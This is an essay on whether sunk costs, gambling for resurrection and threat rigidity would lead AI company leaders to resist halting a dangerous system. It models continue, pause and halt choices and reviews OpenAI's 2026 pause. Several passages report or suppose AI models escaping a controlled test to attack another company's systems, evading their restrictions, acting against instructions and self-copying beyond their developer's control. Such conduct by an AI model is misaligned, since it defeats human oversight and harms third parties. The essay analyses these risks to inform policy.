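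Miller and Barber (2016), in *It's only money*, varied the size of the losses. They described an imaginary US military intervention and used the government's estimate of the value of a statistical life to make losses of money and lives comparable. Past losses did not make people more committed in any version. Larger losses made people want to withdraw when the United States had contributed only money, but losses made no difference to support when it had lost lives. This was true whether the losses were as high as in the Iraq War or as low as in the US intervention in Somalia. This study is the most direct test of the three because it separates the size of the loss from the rhetoric about it, and its results contradict the premise.

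*Don't Mention the War* (Kuijpers and Schumacher, 2020) cites a survey experiment in which members of the public were willing to accept more military casualties than civilian leaders or senior officers were. If leaders are generally more cautious about casualties, surveys of the public may overstate leaders' willingness to continue a war.

In an experiment reported in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), Jonathan Renshon gave senior political and military leaders an investment task with real money, presented as a story of war and peace. He found that fear of losing status made people more likely to keep putting money into a losing investment, but that having power reduced this effect. The stakes were far lower than in a war, and the leaders were in no danger. The result suggests that a threat to an AI company's standing might matter more to the company's head than the amount already spent.

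### Leaders who gamble on a late recovery

A leader may also prolong a losing war because he would lose his job if the war were lost. In 1994 the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke called this "gambling for resurrection". In their model, a leader acts on behalf of the public but knows more than the public about how the war is going. If voters will remove him after any defeat, he has little to lose personally by fighting on, even when the country has a great deal to lose.

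Suppose a president will certainly lose office if he accepts defeat today. If he fights for another year, there is a 10% chance of victory and a 90% chance of the same defeat with 20,000 more deaths. Fighting on may be a terrible choice for the country, but it raises his chance of keeping office from zero to 10%. This calculation is the same however many soldiers have already died, so it does not involve the sunk-cost effect. It also differs from loss framing, because it only requires the president to care more about his own future than the country's, not to misjudge anything or feel differently about losses and gains.

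The model implies that leaders whom the public does not blame for a war should find it easier to stop. Sarah Croco examined this in a 2011 study. She counted leaders as culpable if they were in power when their country entered the war or had a political connection to someone who was. She found that domestic audiences tended to punish culpable leaders for losing but to spare those who were not culpable. A culpable leader therefore has a stronger incentive to keep fighting for a better result.

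Individual cases are harder to interpret. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon each inherited a war from a president of the other party. Eisenhower reached an armistice in Korea about six months after taking office, though Stalin's death had also made a settlement easier. Nixon kept the United States in the Vietnam War for four more years. Leaders who take over during a war may also have won power by promising to end it, in which case their willingness to stop partly explains why they are in office.

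If the head of an AI company expected a full halt to ruin it, she might gamble in the same way, because bankruptcy limits how much more the company and its shareholders can lose but doesn't limit the harm to everyone else. She would have less reason to gamble if she thought the AI could kill her too, or if she could go to prison for continuing after a warning. Replacing her might help if the new head would not be blamed, but the new head would still have a reason to gamble if a halt also meant losing the job.

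### How threats make people rigid

In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that threats make individuals, groups and organisations less flexible. According to their threat-rigidity thesis, people under threat take in less information, depend more on what they already believe, and fall back on the responses they know best. Organisations also tend to concentrate decisions at the top. These reactions can work well if the familiar response suits the problem, but they can be disastrous if conditions have changed enough to require a new one.

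Berman and Dismukes explain that acute stress narrows pilots' attention and reduces how much information they can keep in mind. Continuing a difficult approach also creates more work, and overloaded crews often respond to one event after another without asking whether the landing will succeed. Orasanu and Martin add that people under stress return to their most familiar responses, which may be wrong for a rare emergency. Pilots land on almost every flight and seldom abandon an approach, so landing is the more familiar response.

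Threat rigidity predicts persistence only when persisting is the familiar response. Operators who had often practised an emergency shutdown might carry it out more readily under threat. Engineers at an AI company are probably more used to fixing faults while the service keeps running, so in a crisis they might repair one fault after another when they should switch everything off. This could happen as easily at a company that bought its model cheaply as at one that spent billions developing it.

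It is less clear whether stress or haste strengthens the sunk-cost effect itself, because most sunk-cost experiments have let people answer calmly. People in a hurry might rely more on a simple rule such as "don't waste", but they would also have less time to justify their earlier decisions. A suitable experiment would vary both the deadline and the amount already spent. If a short deadline made everyone more likely to continue, the result would fit threat rigidity. A stronger sunk-cost effect would instead widen the gap between people who had spent a lot and people who had spent little.

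### When the danger is obvious

Bowen argues that escalation often depends on ambiguous feedback. If danger becomes obvious, people no longer have to guess whether a setback is temporary, and they may stop at once whatever they have spent. The Dallas–Fort Worth data provide some support. Far from the airport, where they had room to manoeuvre, pilots usually avoided clearly intense storms. They also avoided storms more often in daylight. Around storms with frequent lightning, they turned away in 60% of daytime encounters and 31% of night encounters, though the night figure comes from only 42 encounters. Rhoda and Pawlak suggest that pilots may judge a storm partly by how it looks.

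Knowing that continuing would hurt someone may also weaken the influence of past costs. In the largest of the three experiments by Hamzagic and colleagues, 181 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to continue with various plans. One plan was to keep watching a film that was terrifying a child in their care. A high past cost raised the ratings by 9.8 points when continuing was merely unpleasant and by 4.3 points when it harmed someone else. However, the second experiment had found no clear difference, and upsetting a child at the cinema is far less serious than a mass emergency. The researchers also expect past costs to have more influence when stopping would hurt others. Halting an AI system that hospitals relied on could be such a case.

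However, in the experiments in *Wronging past rights* (2019), people were more willing to continue a futile and immoral action when they had already invested in it, and past investment made such actions seem more acceptable. There was also preliminary evidence that past costs mattered more when the action was immoral. Awareness of harm therefore does not reliably protect against the sunk-cost effect.

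Clear warnings do not always stop people either. In March 2000, Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 approached a short runway at Burbank, California, far too high and fast. At 1,000 feet it was more than 50 knots over its target speed and descending at over three times the proper rate. Automatic warnings to pull up sounded repeatedly in the cockpit. The pilots landed anyway, and the plane crashed through a fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a service station, seriously injuring two passengers.

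Berman and Dismukes argue that the pilots could tell they were high and fast, but that it was unclear whether they could correct the approach in time. The first officer kept quiet because he could see that the captain was doing everything he could to fix it. Similarly, people in charge of a dangerous AI system might be certain that it was out of control and still believe that cutting off its internet access would be enough.

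## Which costs of halting AI are sunk and which are not

A full halt could cost an AI company billions of dollars, much of it in future losses, whereas a captain who abandons a landing usually loses some fuel and half an hour. The third premise of the argument about AI is that investment in AI is the kind that makes people persist because of past spending. This premise can be true only of the costs that are already sunk.

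### What companies have spent and what they have promised

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Capital spending pays for lasting assets such as buildings and servers. The four companies now expect to spend $720–740 billion for the whole year, slightly more than the figure West gave the Senate.

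| $ billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 |

In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) reports Microsoft's quarterly figure and confirms Alphabet's. Not all of the money is for AI. Amazon's cloud computing division, which sells many services besides AI, accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's total.

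Over their whole history, the four companies have put more than $2 trillion into capital spending, by Fitzgerald's count. They have promised even more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, describes a Bloomberg tally of what these four and the software company Oracle have committed to future spending. It came to $1.3 trillion for leases that have yet to start and $1.9 trillion for equipment, energy and other orders. Some of the leases run for 30 years. The companies' own filings for 30 September, which Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, summarises, are consistent with Bloomberg's totals for the two largest spenders:

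| $ billion | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 924.4 | 130.5 |
| Meta | 454.5 | 355.7 |
| Amazon | 254.4 | 164.9 |

These figures are hard to compare. When the price or quantity in a contract can vary, Alphabet counts the most it might have to pay over several years, whereas Meta and Amazon count the least. Amazon also leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel. The Bloomberg tally excludes existing leases and debt, according to IT之家's Chinese report on it, *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Leung's *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (2026) puts the same five companies' debt in July at about $430 billion, correcting a widely shared article that had added up future leases and purchases and called the sum debt.

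Such promises are not sunk costs until the money is spent, though people often describe them as money already invested. *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026), an essay by David Roche in Engelsberg Ideas, compares the $3.1 trillion "invested" in American AI since 2013 with the cost of the Vietnam War and the Apollo programme. But that figure includes commitments that do not yet appear on balance sheets, which Roche estimates at about $2.4 trillion for the largest AI companies. Much of the money in his comparison has therefore not been spent.

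### What a halt would cost

Suppose a company is considering a full halt of all its AI systems. Its finance department might draw up a list like this one:

| Item | What happens in a halt | Should it affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Past training runs and construction | The money is gone either way | No |
| Chips, land and power connections | The company can sell or reuse some of them | Yes, for what they would fetch |
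| Rent, debt payments and binding orders | The company owes them either way | Only if it might be unable to pay |
| Orders it can cancel, and electricity it need not buy | The company saves the money, less any fees | Yes, in favour of halting |
| Income from customers | The company loses it | Yes |
| Position relative to rivals | The company may fall behind | Yes |

Only the top row is purely a sunk cost, and even there the money already spent on a half-built data center has to be separated from the money needed to finish it. Alphabet had $145 billion of assets not yet in service on 30 September, mostly equipment and buildings still in construction or assembly. The company has spent that money, but finishing the work will cost more, and it could still avoid some of that further spending.

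Chips lose value quickly. Fitzgerald reports that about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last about six years. The rest went on data centers, with expected lives of 7 to 40 years. If a company spreads the cost of $36 billion of new servers evenly over six years, their value in its accounts falls by $500 million a month. The price a buyer would pay could fall faster or slower.

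If a company plans to keep its servers, they will lose value as they age whether they are on or off, so that loss is not a cost of pausing. Switching them off for a month costs the company the income they would have earned in that time. Counting the lost value as well would overstate the cost of the pause.

How much a company could recover by selling its chips depends on who else has halted. If one company halted, its rivals would probably be glad to buy them. If a government halted the whole industry, almost everyone who wanted AI chips would be trying to sell them at once. Meta, for example, may have to pay up to $14.7 billion over five years under one cloud computing contract, but it will owe less if the provider sells the capacity to someone else. In an industry-wide halt, the provider might not find another buyer. Land and power connections should hold their value better, because factories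 and ordinary data centers need them too.

Future rent and debt payments are not sunk costs, but if the company must make them whatever it decides, they cancel out of the comparison, as the desalination company's unbreakable contract did. Meta's planned Hyperion data center in Louisiana is less clear-cut. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that a joint venture sold about $27 billion in bonds to fund the project. Meta will rent the site for four years from 2029, for about $12.3 billion, and can extend the lease to 20 years. If it leaves before then, it must make up any losses to the bondholders. Meta thinks this unlikely and has recorded no liability for it, so a halt that made it leave early could require a payment that does not appear on its balance sheet. That payment would be a cost of leaving because Meta could avoid it by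 staying, whereas it owes the first four years' rent either way.

The cost of electricity is partly avoidable. Alphabet's energy agreements last between 3 and 26 years and generally have "take-or-pay" terms, so Alphabet pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses any. Ending such an agreement early usually means paying a substantial fee. Shutting down a data center immediately might therefore save much less than its normal electricity bill.

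Payments that a company owes whether or not it halts can still make a halt dangerous for it, because it needs income to pay them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, owes billions of dollars for computing, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). (An S-1 is the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion and the company's cash at $131 billion. Anthropic would still owe this money after a full halt, which would end its income immediately.

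Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft could pay the rent from their other businesses for a while, though they have less spare cash than they used to. The four largest spenders together had $62 billion left over after running costs and capital spending in the past year, down from $209 billion the year before. In a halt, they could also save cash by cutting capital spending they had not yet committed to.

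Business lost to rivals is a real cost to the company that halts its AI, but much of it is not a cost to society. If customers take $10 billion of business from a halted company to a competitor that serves them equally well, the competitor gains what the halted company loses. A government deciding whether to order a halt should therefore give this loss less weight than the company does. It should also check whether the competitor's system has the same fault, because if it does, halting would achieve much less once customers switch.

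Companies can reduce the cost of losing ground to rivals by halting together. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing indicates that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also argues in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. This argument need not be an excuse, because a company that had spent nothing would have the same reason to worry about rivals.

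### Why a finished data center keeps running

Past spending also changes future costs, which is probably the main reason companies with the biggest investments would resist a halt. Suppose a company plans a data center that will cost $10 billion to build and $500 million a year to run. It will last six years, earn $2.5 billion a year, and have no resale value. The running costs include $200 million a year for electricity under a take-or-pay contract that the company will sign when it starts building.

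Before construction, the company expects to earn $15 billion and spend $13 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. If the directors learned that the data center would do $3 billion of harm to other people, and counted that harm as their own loss, they would not build it.

Once the building is finished and the contract signed, the company can avoid only $300 million a year, or $1.8 billion over six years. Running the data center now leaves it $13.2 billion better off than closing it. The same directors would keep it open even if it did $12 billion of harm, because the costs that used to count against the project are now sunk, not because they have become less careful or more attached to it.

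The gap would be smaller if the company could sell the equipment, but the general point holds for anything that is expensive to build and cheap to run. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* reproduces an example from the 1880s, when Thomas Edison's lamp factory was running below capacity. He found that he could make 25% more lamps for only 2% more money, so he did, and sold the extra ones in Europe for less than the average cost of a lamp, which his associates thought foolish. The sales were profitable because most of the factory's costs were the same whether or not it made the extra lamps.

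Developers can make a project harder to stop by building quickly. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building power plants before opponents noticed. Once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us." Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but a partly built plant costs less to finish than one not yet started, so an official who completely ignored past spending might still let construction continue.

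Long contracts have a similar effect before construction begins. A company that halts before signing an order saves the whole price, but one that halts afterwards may save only what it can negotiate back from the supplier. Alphabet's commitments are nearly eight times what they were a year ago. Each new binding contract reduces what a company would save by stopping, so a government that thinks it may one day need to halt AI has reason to settle the terms of a halt early.

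### When past spending is worth considering

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to pay attention to sunk costs because of information, reputation, or limits on money and time. They also argue from option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Each of these reasons applies to AI, but less well than to an ordinary investment.

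Past spending can indicate how near a project is to success, as the nine empty boxes do in the search for a key. A training run that has used most of its planned computing may well be close to producing a useful model. But this helps predict what the model will be able to do, not whether it is safe. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, whose faults could do more damage. If a safety test has gone badly, heavy past spending on the model may therefore be a reason for more caution.

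Baliga and Ely's *Mnemonomics*, which treats past spending as a substitute for a forgotten forecast, is even less help to a company in an emergency. An AI developer presumably keeps its old forecasts, and if the forecasters did not know about the danger, remembering how confident they were does not help.

The argument from reputation is stronger. McAfee and colleagues point out that partners invest more in a joint project when they trust each other to finish it. In the extracts that *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* reprints, they compare this with divorce laws that make leaving a marriage costly, which may encourage both spouses to put more into it. AI depends on such partnerships. Alphabet, for example, has agreements that reserve suppliers' production capacity as far ahead as 2032. A chip maker would hesitate to build a factory for a customer that might cancel its order after one alarming test.

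A company can protect its reputation for keeping commitments and still be willing to halt. If it tells suppliers in advance which dangers would make it stop, and who would pay for the interruption, halting on those grounds breaks no promise. A reputation for stopping when necessary would also help the company, especially with regulators and with customers whose businesses depend on its models.

Limited money can also make continuing rational. A company that has put nearly all its funds into one project may be unable to afford another, so giving up the project means giving up altogether. An AI start-up with a flawed model and no money to train a replacement has more reason to try to repair it than Amazon would. Limited time can have the same effect, because a company with only a few years to recover the cost of a new project has less to gain by switching. These are real reasons for the company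 to continue, but they do not make the flawed model less dangerous to other people.

McAfee and colleagues use nuclear plants to illustrate option value. Some of the apparent stubbornness of US electricity companies that kept unprofitable reactors open in the 1970s and 1980s may have been a sensible reluctance to do something irreversible. Closing a reactor means dismantling or entombing it, and restarting one is extremely expensive. Energy prices were also varying a great deal, and a company that kept its reactor going would still have it if electricity became expensive again.

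A company can switch off an AI model, keep its weights (the numbers produced by training), and reload them a month or a year later. It would not get everything back, since staff might leave, customers might sign with rivals and the chips would be older. Still, restarting a model should be far easier than rebuilding a reactor, so a company can usually reverse a pause.

A company that keeps running a possibly dangerous AI system might lose the chance to stop, because the system could copy itself onto computers the company does not control or help someone build a weapon. Pindyck, in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, makes the same point about building a factory. A firm that invests when the market is uncertain gives up the option to wait for more information, and he counts the value of that option as part of the investment's cost. The company running the AI system may also be giving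 up an option, and it could be worth more than the data center.

### Continue, pause or stop

Whether uncertainty favours continuing or pausing depends on what the company can still do when the uncertainty ends. Suppose engineers find signs that a model may be acting against its instructions. They think there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and a three-month investigation will settle the matter. The company has three choices:

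- It can continue to run the model during the investigation, earning $4 billion. If the model proves safe, it will go on to earn another $40 billion.
- It can pause the model. It earns nothing for three months and loses some customers to rivals, so if the model proves safe it will earn only $35 billion afterwards.
- It can stop for good now and sell its equipment for $5 billion. It could also do this after the investigation, for the same price, if the model proves dangerous.

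These figures are after running costs. They leave out past spending, rent and debt payments because these are the same in every case.

If the model is dangerous, it will do $10 billion of damage every three months for as long as it runs. Suppose first that the company can always switch it off. It would then do $10 billion of damage during the investigation and no more. The average results, in billions, are:

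- Continue: 4 + 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (5 − 10) = 35
- Pause: 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 5 = 29
- Stop for good: 5

Continuing is best. The company learns the truth whether or not it pauses, and it can act on what it learns, so it has little reason to give up income and customers while it waits. It should pause only if the chance of danger is above 60%.

Now suppose that a dangerous model would use the three months to spread to other people's computers, where it would go on doing damage at the same rate for five years. The total would be $200 billion, and switching off the original would not reduce it. Pausing and stopping are worth the same as before, but the calculation for continuing changes:

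- Continue: 4 + 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (5 − 200) = −3

Pausing is now the best choice and continuing is the worst, because the company can no longer use the results of the investigation to limit the damage. The model is no more likely to be dangerous than before, and it does no more damage in its first three months. Pausing would now be right at any chance of danger above about 4.4%.

If the company in the example had to choose immediately between running the model and closing it for good, closing would be better, and would be worth $5 billion. Being able to pause and keep that choice open raises the value to $29 billion, so the option to pause is worth $24 billion.

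All this assumes that the investigation gives the right answer. If it would miss half of all dangerous models, pausing and then resuming after a clean result would be worth only $9 billion on average. If it would miss three-quarters, the same plan would lose $1 billion on average, and the company should stop for good. A pause is valuable for what people learn during it, and a company that switched everything off and waited three months would learn nothing.

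*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out this trade-off more generally, with a model in which a laboratory pauses development to learn how to make it safer. The pause is not perfectly safe, because some danger remains while the researchers work. If w is the danger that an extra month of pause adds, A is the danger still ahead, and m is the fraction of that danger that a month's learning removes, then:

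net benefit of a month's pause = m × A − w

If researchers learn nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds danger. In one worked case, the cumulative danger ahead is 1.386, which gives a probability of harm of 1 − e^(−1.386), or 75%. A year's pause lowers the danger by 0.875, to 0.511, and the probability to 40%. Learning at its initial rate would achieve the same reduction in about seven and a half months, but the pause takes twelve because each month's learning removes a fraction of a danger that earlier learning has already reduced.

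The benefit also grows when the company devotes more of its computing to safety during the pause. This is harder in a full halt, because the company might have to switch off the systems that its researchers need to study. But it may also still be paying rent on many idle chips. If those chips can run smaller models safely, the company could use them to find out what went wrong, and part of the rent would no longer be wasted.

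### Bias and financial interest

In the example, continuing was far worse than pausing if the damage could spread, but most of that damage would fall on other people. Suppose the company expected to pay for only $20 billion of the $200 billion, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. Continuing would then be worth 4 + 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (5 − 20) = $33 billion to the company, compared with $29 billion for pausing. So it would continue without making any mistake about sunk costs. At a 20% chance of danger, continuing is worth more to the company whenever it would bear less than $40 billion of the damage.

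This makes it hard to infer bias from a company's reluctance to halt. A useful test adapts Heyne's question about the smelly lake. If the company had inherited all its models, chips and contracts, how much less would it object to a halt? It would still lose income from customers, owe rent and worry about rivals. Only the money spent on past training and construction would drop off the finance department's list.

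Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money compared with what it has committed to spend. By Mowshowitz's account, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used about $10 billion of investors' money, though it has also spent income from customers. Its computing commitments are about 80 times that $10 billion. If Anthropic resisted a halt, its future bills would be a much better explanation than the money it has already spent. Its founders might also want to defend years of their own work, a motive that wouldn't appear in any financial statement.

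The older technology companies have sunk far more, but evidence from other industries suggests that past costs would influence them less than current conditions. In Guenzel's study of acquisitions, an accidental rise in the price paid made companies slightly slower to sell the acquired business, while financial distress in that business's industry made them much quicker. These are different kinds of change, so we can't learn much about AI by comparing the size of their effects, but chief executives clearly paid attention to current conditions. Resistance to a halt would probably come mostly from real financial interest, with bias adding to it. Nobody has the data to estimate the share of each.

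A small bias could still change the decision when the choice is close, and it could take the form of optimism rather than a wish to avoid waste. In Arkes and Blumer's story about the radar-evading plane, students whose imaginary company had already invested were more optimistic about the plane's success. If the head of an AI company became slightly more optimistic for the same reason, she might put the chance of danger at 4% when the evidence supported 5%. In the example with irreversible damage, pausing is the right decision above 4.4%, so she would continue when she should pause.

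The two causes call for different remedies. A new decision-maker with no past choices to defend might judge the danger more accurately. But she would face the same rent, rivals and lost income, and if others would bear most of the damage, she would have the same reason to continue. Removing that reason requires changing what the company stands to gain or lose. For example, a law could make it pay for more of the harm it causes, or its contracts could suspend payments during a safety halt. New York did something similar when it offered LILCO higher electricity rates for giving up the Shoreham plant.

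However, changing the payoffs would not correct a mistaken belief about the danger. An executive who wrongly thought the danger was 4% would continue even if her company had to pay for all $200 billion of the damage, because she would underestimate the chance of having to pay. Companies that expect a government to compensate them for their losses in a halt also have less reason to avoid building systems that might need to be halted.

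## Whether past investment favours mild measures over a full halt

The fourth premise of the argument about AI is that leaders who are reluctant to give up an investment would try mild measures before accepting a full halt. Hardly any research tests that step. Arkes and Blumer's students could only finish the radar-evading plane or abandon it, and bidders on Swoopo could only pay for another bid or leave. Staw's participants had options in between, since they could divide $20 million between two divisions however they liked. But dividing the money hedges a bet and does not make either division less dangerous.

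A direct test would let people carry on with a project, restrict it or stop it, and vary how much they had already spent. If people who had spent more chose to restrict the project where others stopped it, the premise would have good support. But past spending might also lead people who would have restricted the project to carry on unchanged. Heavily invested leaders would then take fewer measures of any kind, even mild ones. Without such an experiment, the evidence has to come from research on related questions and from what AI companies have done.

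### What a partial measure protects

Suppose engineers find that a company's new model has been getting around its restrictions. The head of the company announces a security overhaul, cuts the model off from the internet for a month and adds monitoring. She can still believe she was right to build the model, because the overhaul treats the problem as a failure of the safeguards. It also postpones the sure loss that a full halt would bring, which matters if she measures gains and losses from where she stood before the investment.

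Concern for her reputation has a less predictable effect. She can look responsible by ordering an overhaul, without conceding that the project was a mistake. But if she alone knows about the bad test, even a mild measure will prompt questions from her board, so she may prefer to do nothing. And if she expects everyone to blame her for a catastrophe, she may want the most drastic measure available.

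A partial measure can also be a new investment. A company that spends $500 million on better safeguards after a bad test both restricts its model and puts more money into it. Dhanda and colleagues define escalation broadly enough to include this, though the money may be well spent. If the safeguards then fail, the company's leaders will have another $500 million to justify.

### The urge to act after bad news

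Bad news may make people want to act, almost regardless of what the action is. *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) starts from an earlier study of regret. Participants read about two soccer coaches whose teams had both lost 3–0, one after fielding three new players and the other after changing nothing. Most (78%) thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret. Among participants who also read that both teams had lost their previous match, only 31% thought so. People seem to expect a coach to change something after a defeat.

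Feldman and Wong suspected that this could lead people to continue a failing project if continuing looked like the active choice. They adapted Arkes and Blumer's story about the radar-evading plane. Participants had started a $10 million project and spent half the money when a rival began selling a better version. In one version of the story, the project would close unless they authorised more money, so continuing was the action. In the other, the company had already set aside the whole budget, and the project would carry on unless they ordered it to stop. They rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100:

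| Experiment | Continuing is the action | Stopping is the action | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2 | 39.8 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 53.5 | 45.0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 38.9 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 54.3 | 44.0 | 0.41 |

The combined effect was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). The difference in the second experiment could have been due to chance, but it was in the same direction in all four experiments.

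The two versions of the story differed in more than which choice required action. Only participants who had to act to stop the project read that the company had already approved its entire budget, and in the first experiment they also read that stopping would violate a long-term commitment. Both details should have made them keener to continue, but they were less keen than the other participants. The details therefore cannot explain the result and may have made the measured effect smaller.

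All the participants had spent the same amount, so these experiments do not measure the sunk-cost effect. But they suggest that the effect of bad news on an AI company will depend on what happens if nobody decides anything. A model that is already serving customers keeps running until someone stops it, so the urge to act should favour a halt over doing nothing. In Feldman and Wong's second experiment, people expressed a stronger general preference for acting when acting meant stopping. But if a training programme needs fresh approval at each stage, an executive who wants to respond to a disappointing model can do so by approving the next, larger training run.

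A mild measure might satisfy the same urge to act. Tightening security after an incident is a visible action, and someone who has just done it may feel less need to go further. Feldman and Wong included no such option, so this is a guess about how their finding would extend to a choice among three options.

### The appeal of the middle

In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson reported that products tend to gain customers when they become the middle option in a range. The usual illustration is a later experiment he ran with Amos Tversky. People choosing between two cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, split evenly. When a different group could also choose a third camera at about $470, 57% chose the $240 camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive.

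Simonson also found that the middle option tended to be more attractive to people who expected to justify their choice to others. The head of an AI company has to answer to directors, customers and regulators who want different things. If she adds monitoring, she can tell the cautious ones that she took the warning seriously and the others that she did not overreact.

Choosing a camera is a poor model for choosing an emergency measure, though. Someone who knows little about cameras can sensibly guess that the middle of the range suits an ordinary buyer, and a mid-priced camera is a compromise between price and quality. But the middle of a list of emergency measures doesn't indicate how dangerous an AI system is, and cutting half of a dangerous model's internet access may achieve nothing if the model can do all its damage through the other half.

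Whoever writes the list of options also influences which one is in the middle. If staff offer carrying on, adding monitoring or switching everything off, monitoring is in the middle. If they add shutting down power supplies, which Gruetzemacher includes among the most severe responses, a full halt is no longer the most extreme option. Past spending doesn't change the order of the list, so a preference for middle options could delay a halt even at a company that had spent almost nothing.

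### When a mild measure should come first

A graded response can also be the right one, especially when the evidence of danger is thin. Suppose a company discovers a fault, and its engineers think there is a 70% chance that it is of a kind that better safeguards can fix. The safeguards cost $0.5 billion and fix such faults 90% of the time, so they have a 63% chance of working. A full halt would cost $10 billion in future income. The company can halt now, or it can try the safeguards and halt only if they fail. It should try them first if:

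p × C > c + (1 − p) × H

Here p is the chance that the mild measure works, C is the cost of a full halt, c is the cost of the mild measure, and H is the harm that the delay will do if the measure fails. The left side is what the company can expect to save by avoiding a halt, and the right side is what it can expect to pay for trying the mild measure. With these figures, the safeguards should come first unless the delay could do more than $15.7 billion of harm.

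Now suppose the safeguards fail. Out of 100 such companies, 63 would have fixed the fault, and only 7 of the other 37 have a fault that better safeguards can fix. The chance that the fault is fixable has therefore fallen from 70% to 19%, and a second attempt has only a 17% chance of working. Another attempt is now worthwhile only if the further delay would do less than $1.4 billion of harm.

The sunk-cost effect would change these limits. Imagine that the company's leaders treat the $20 billion they have already spent on the model as something that a halt would waste. To them, a halt seems to cost $30 billion:

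| | Chance that the measure works | Harm from delay that justifies halting at once | The same, with past spending wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 63% | $15.7 billion | $49.7 billion |
| Second attempt, after a failure | 17% | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion |

If the delay could do $30 billion of harm, leaders who ignored past spending would halt at once, while those who counted it would try the safeguards first. The fourth premise describes this behaviour. But leaders would also try the safeguards first if they were too optimistic about them, or if they ignored the harm to other people, who would bear most of it.

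A mild first response is weak evidence of escalation of commitment. The second response is more informative, because the failure of one mild measure should make leaders much less confident in similar ones. If they answer each failure with another measure of the same strength, either they have evidence that the new one is better or they are not learning from the failures.

### The pause that OpenAI announced in August

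OpenAI's decisions in 2026 come closest to testing the premise in practice. In July its models broke out of a controlled test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of the two models involved had not been released, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the company's response to the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped using its most advanced models for research in which they could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed this work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever earns a model high scores on tasks) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned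 reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. Smaller runs and evaluations continued, partly to check that the new safeguards worked. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that other research and work on customer products also continued.

News reports disagree about when OpenAI paused training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the pause to July. ABC News wrote on August 18 that OpenAI "would pause" some training, as if the pause were about to begin, but OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense. Reuters asked the company when the slowdown had started and got no reply. The emergency restrictions clearly began in July, and the public learned about the training pause in August, but its exact dates remain unknown.

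The trigger is also less simple than many headlines suggested. On August 7, OpenAI had slowed work on another model, Astra, because tests suggested that it might have a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) made clear that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, had committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached this level. OpenAI's statement gives both the attack and the concern about Astra as reasons for the August measures. So the company was partly responding to an incident and partly following a rule it had written before it knew which model the rule would affect.

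OpenAI was also rewriting that rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that the company wanted to revise it now that models were approaching its highest thresholds. Experience with real models may well have shown how to improve an old document, but a company that wanted to avoid a burdensome commitment would also rewrite the document around the time the commitment began to matter.

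The pause delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI launched it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that the release was late by "a certain number of weeks" because "everything was paused" after the attack. The claim that everything was paused overstates what OpenAI had described two weeks earlier. In August, chief executive Sam Altman had said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would delay later ones, according to 刘's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Both accounts of the timing could be true if Astra came out soon, but later than it would have without the pause.

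OpenAI said its security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing needed to investigate the attack had probably cost $4–15 million. This estimate excludes idle equipment, engineers' time and the effect of later releases.

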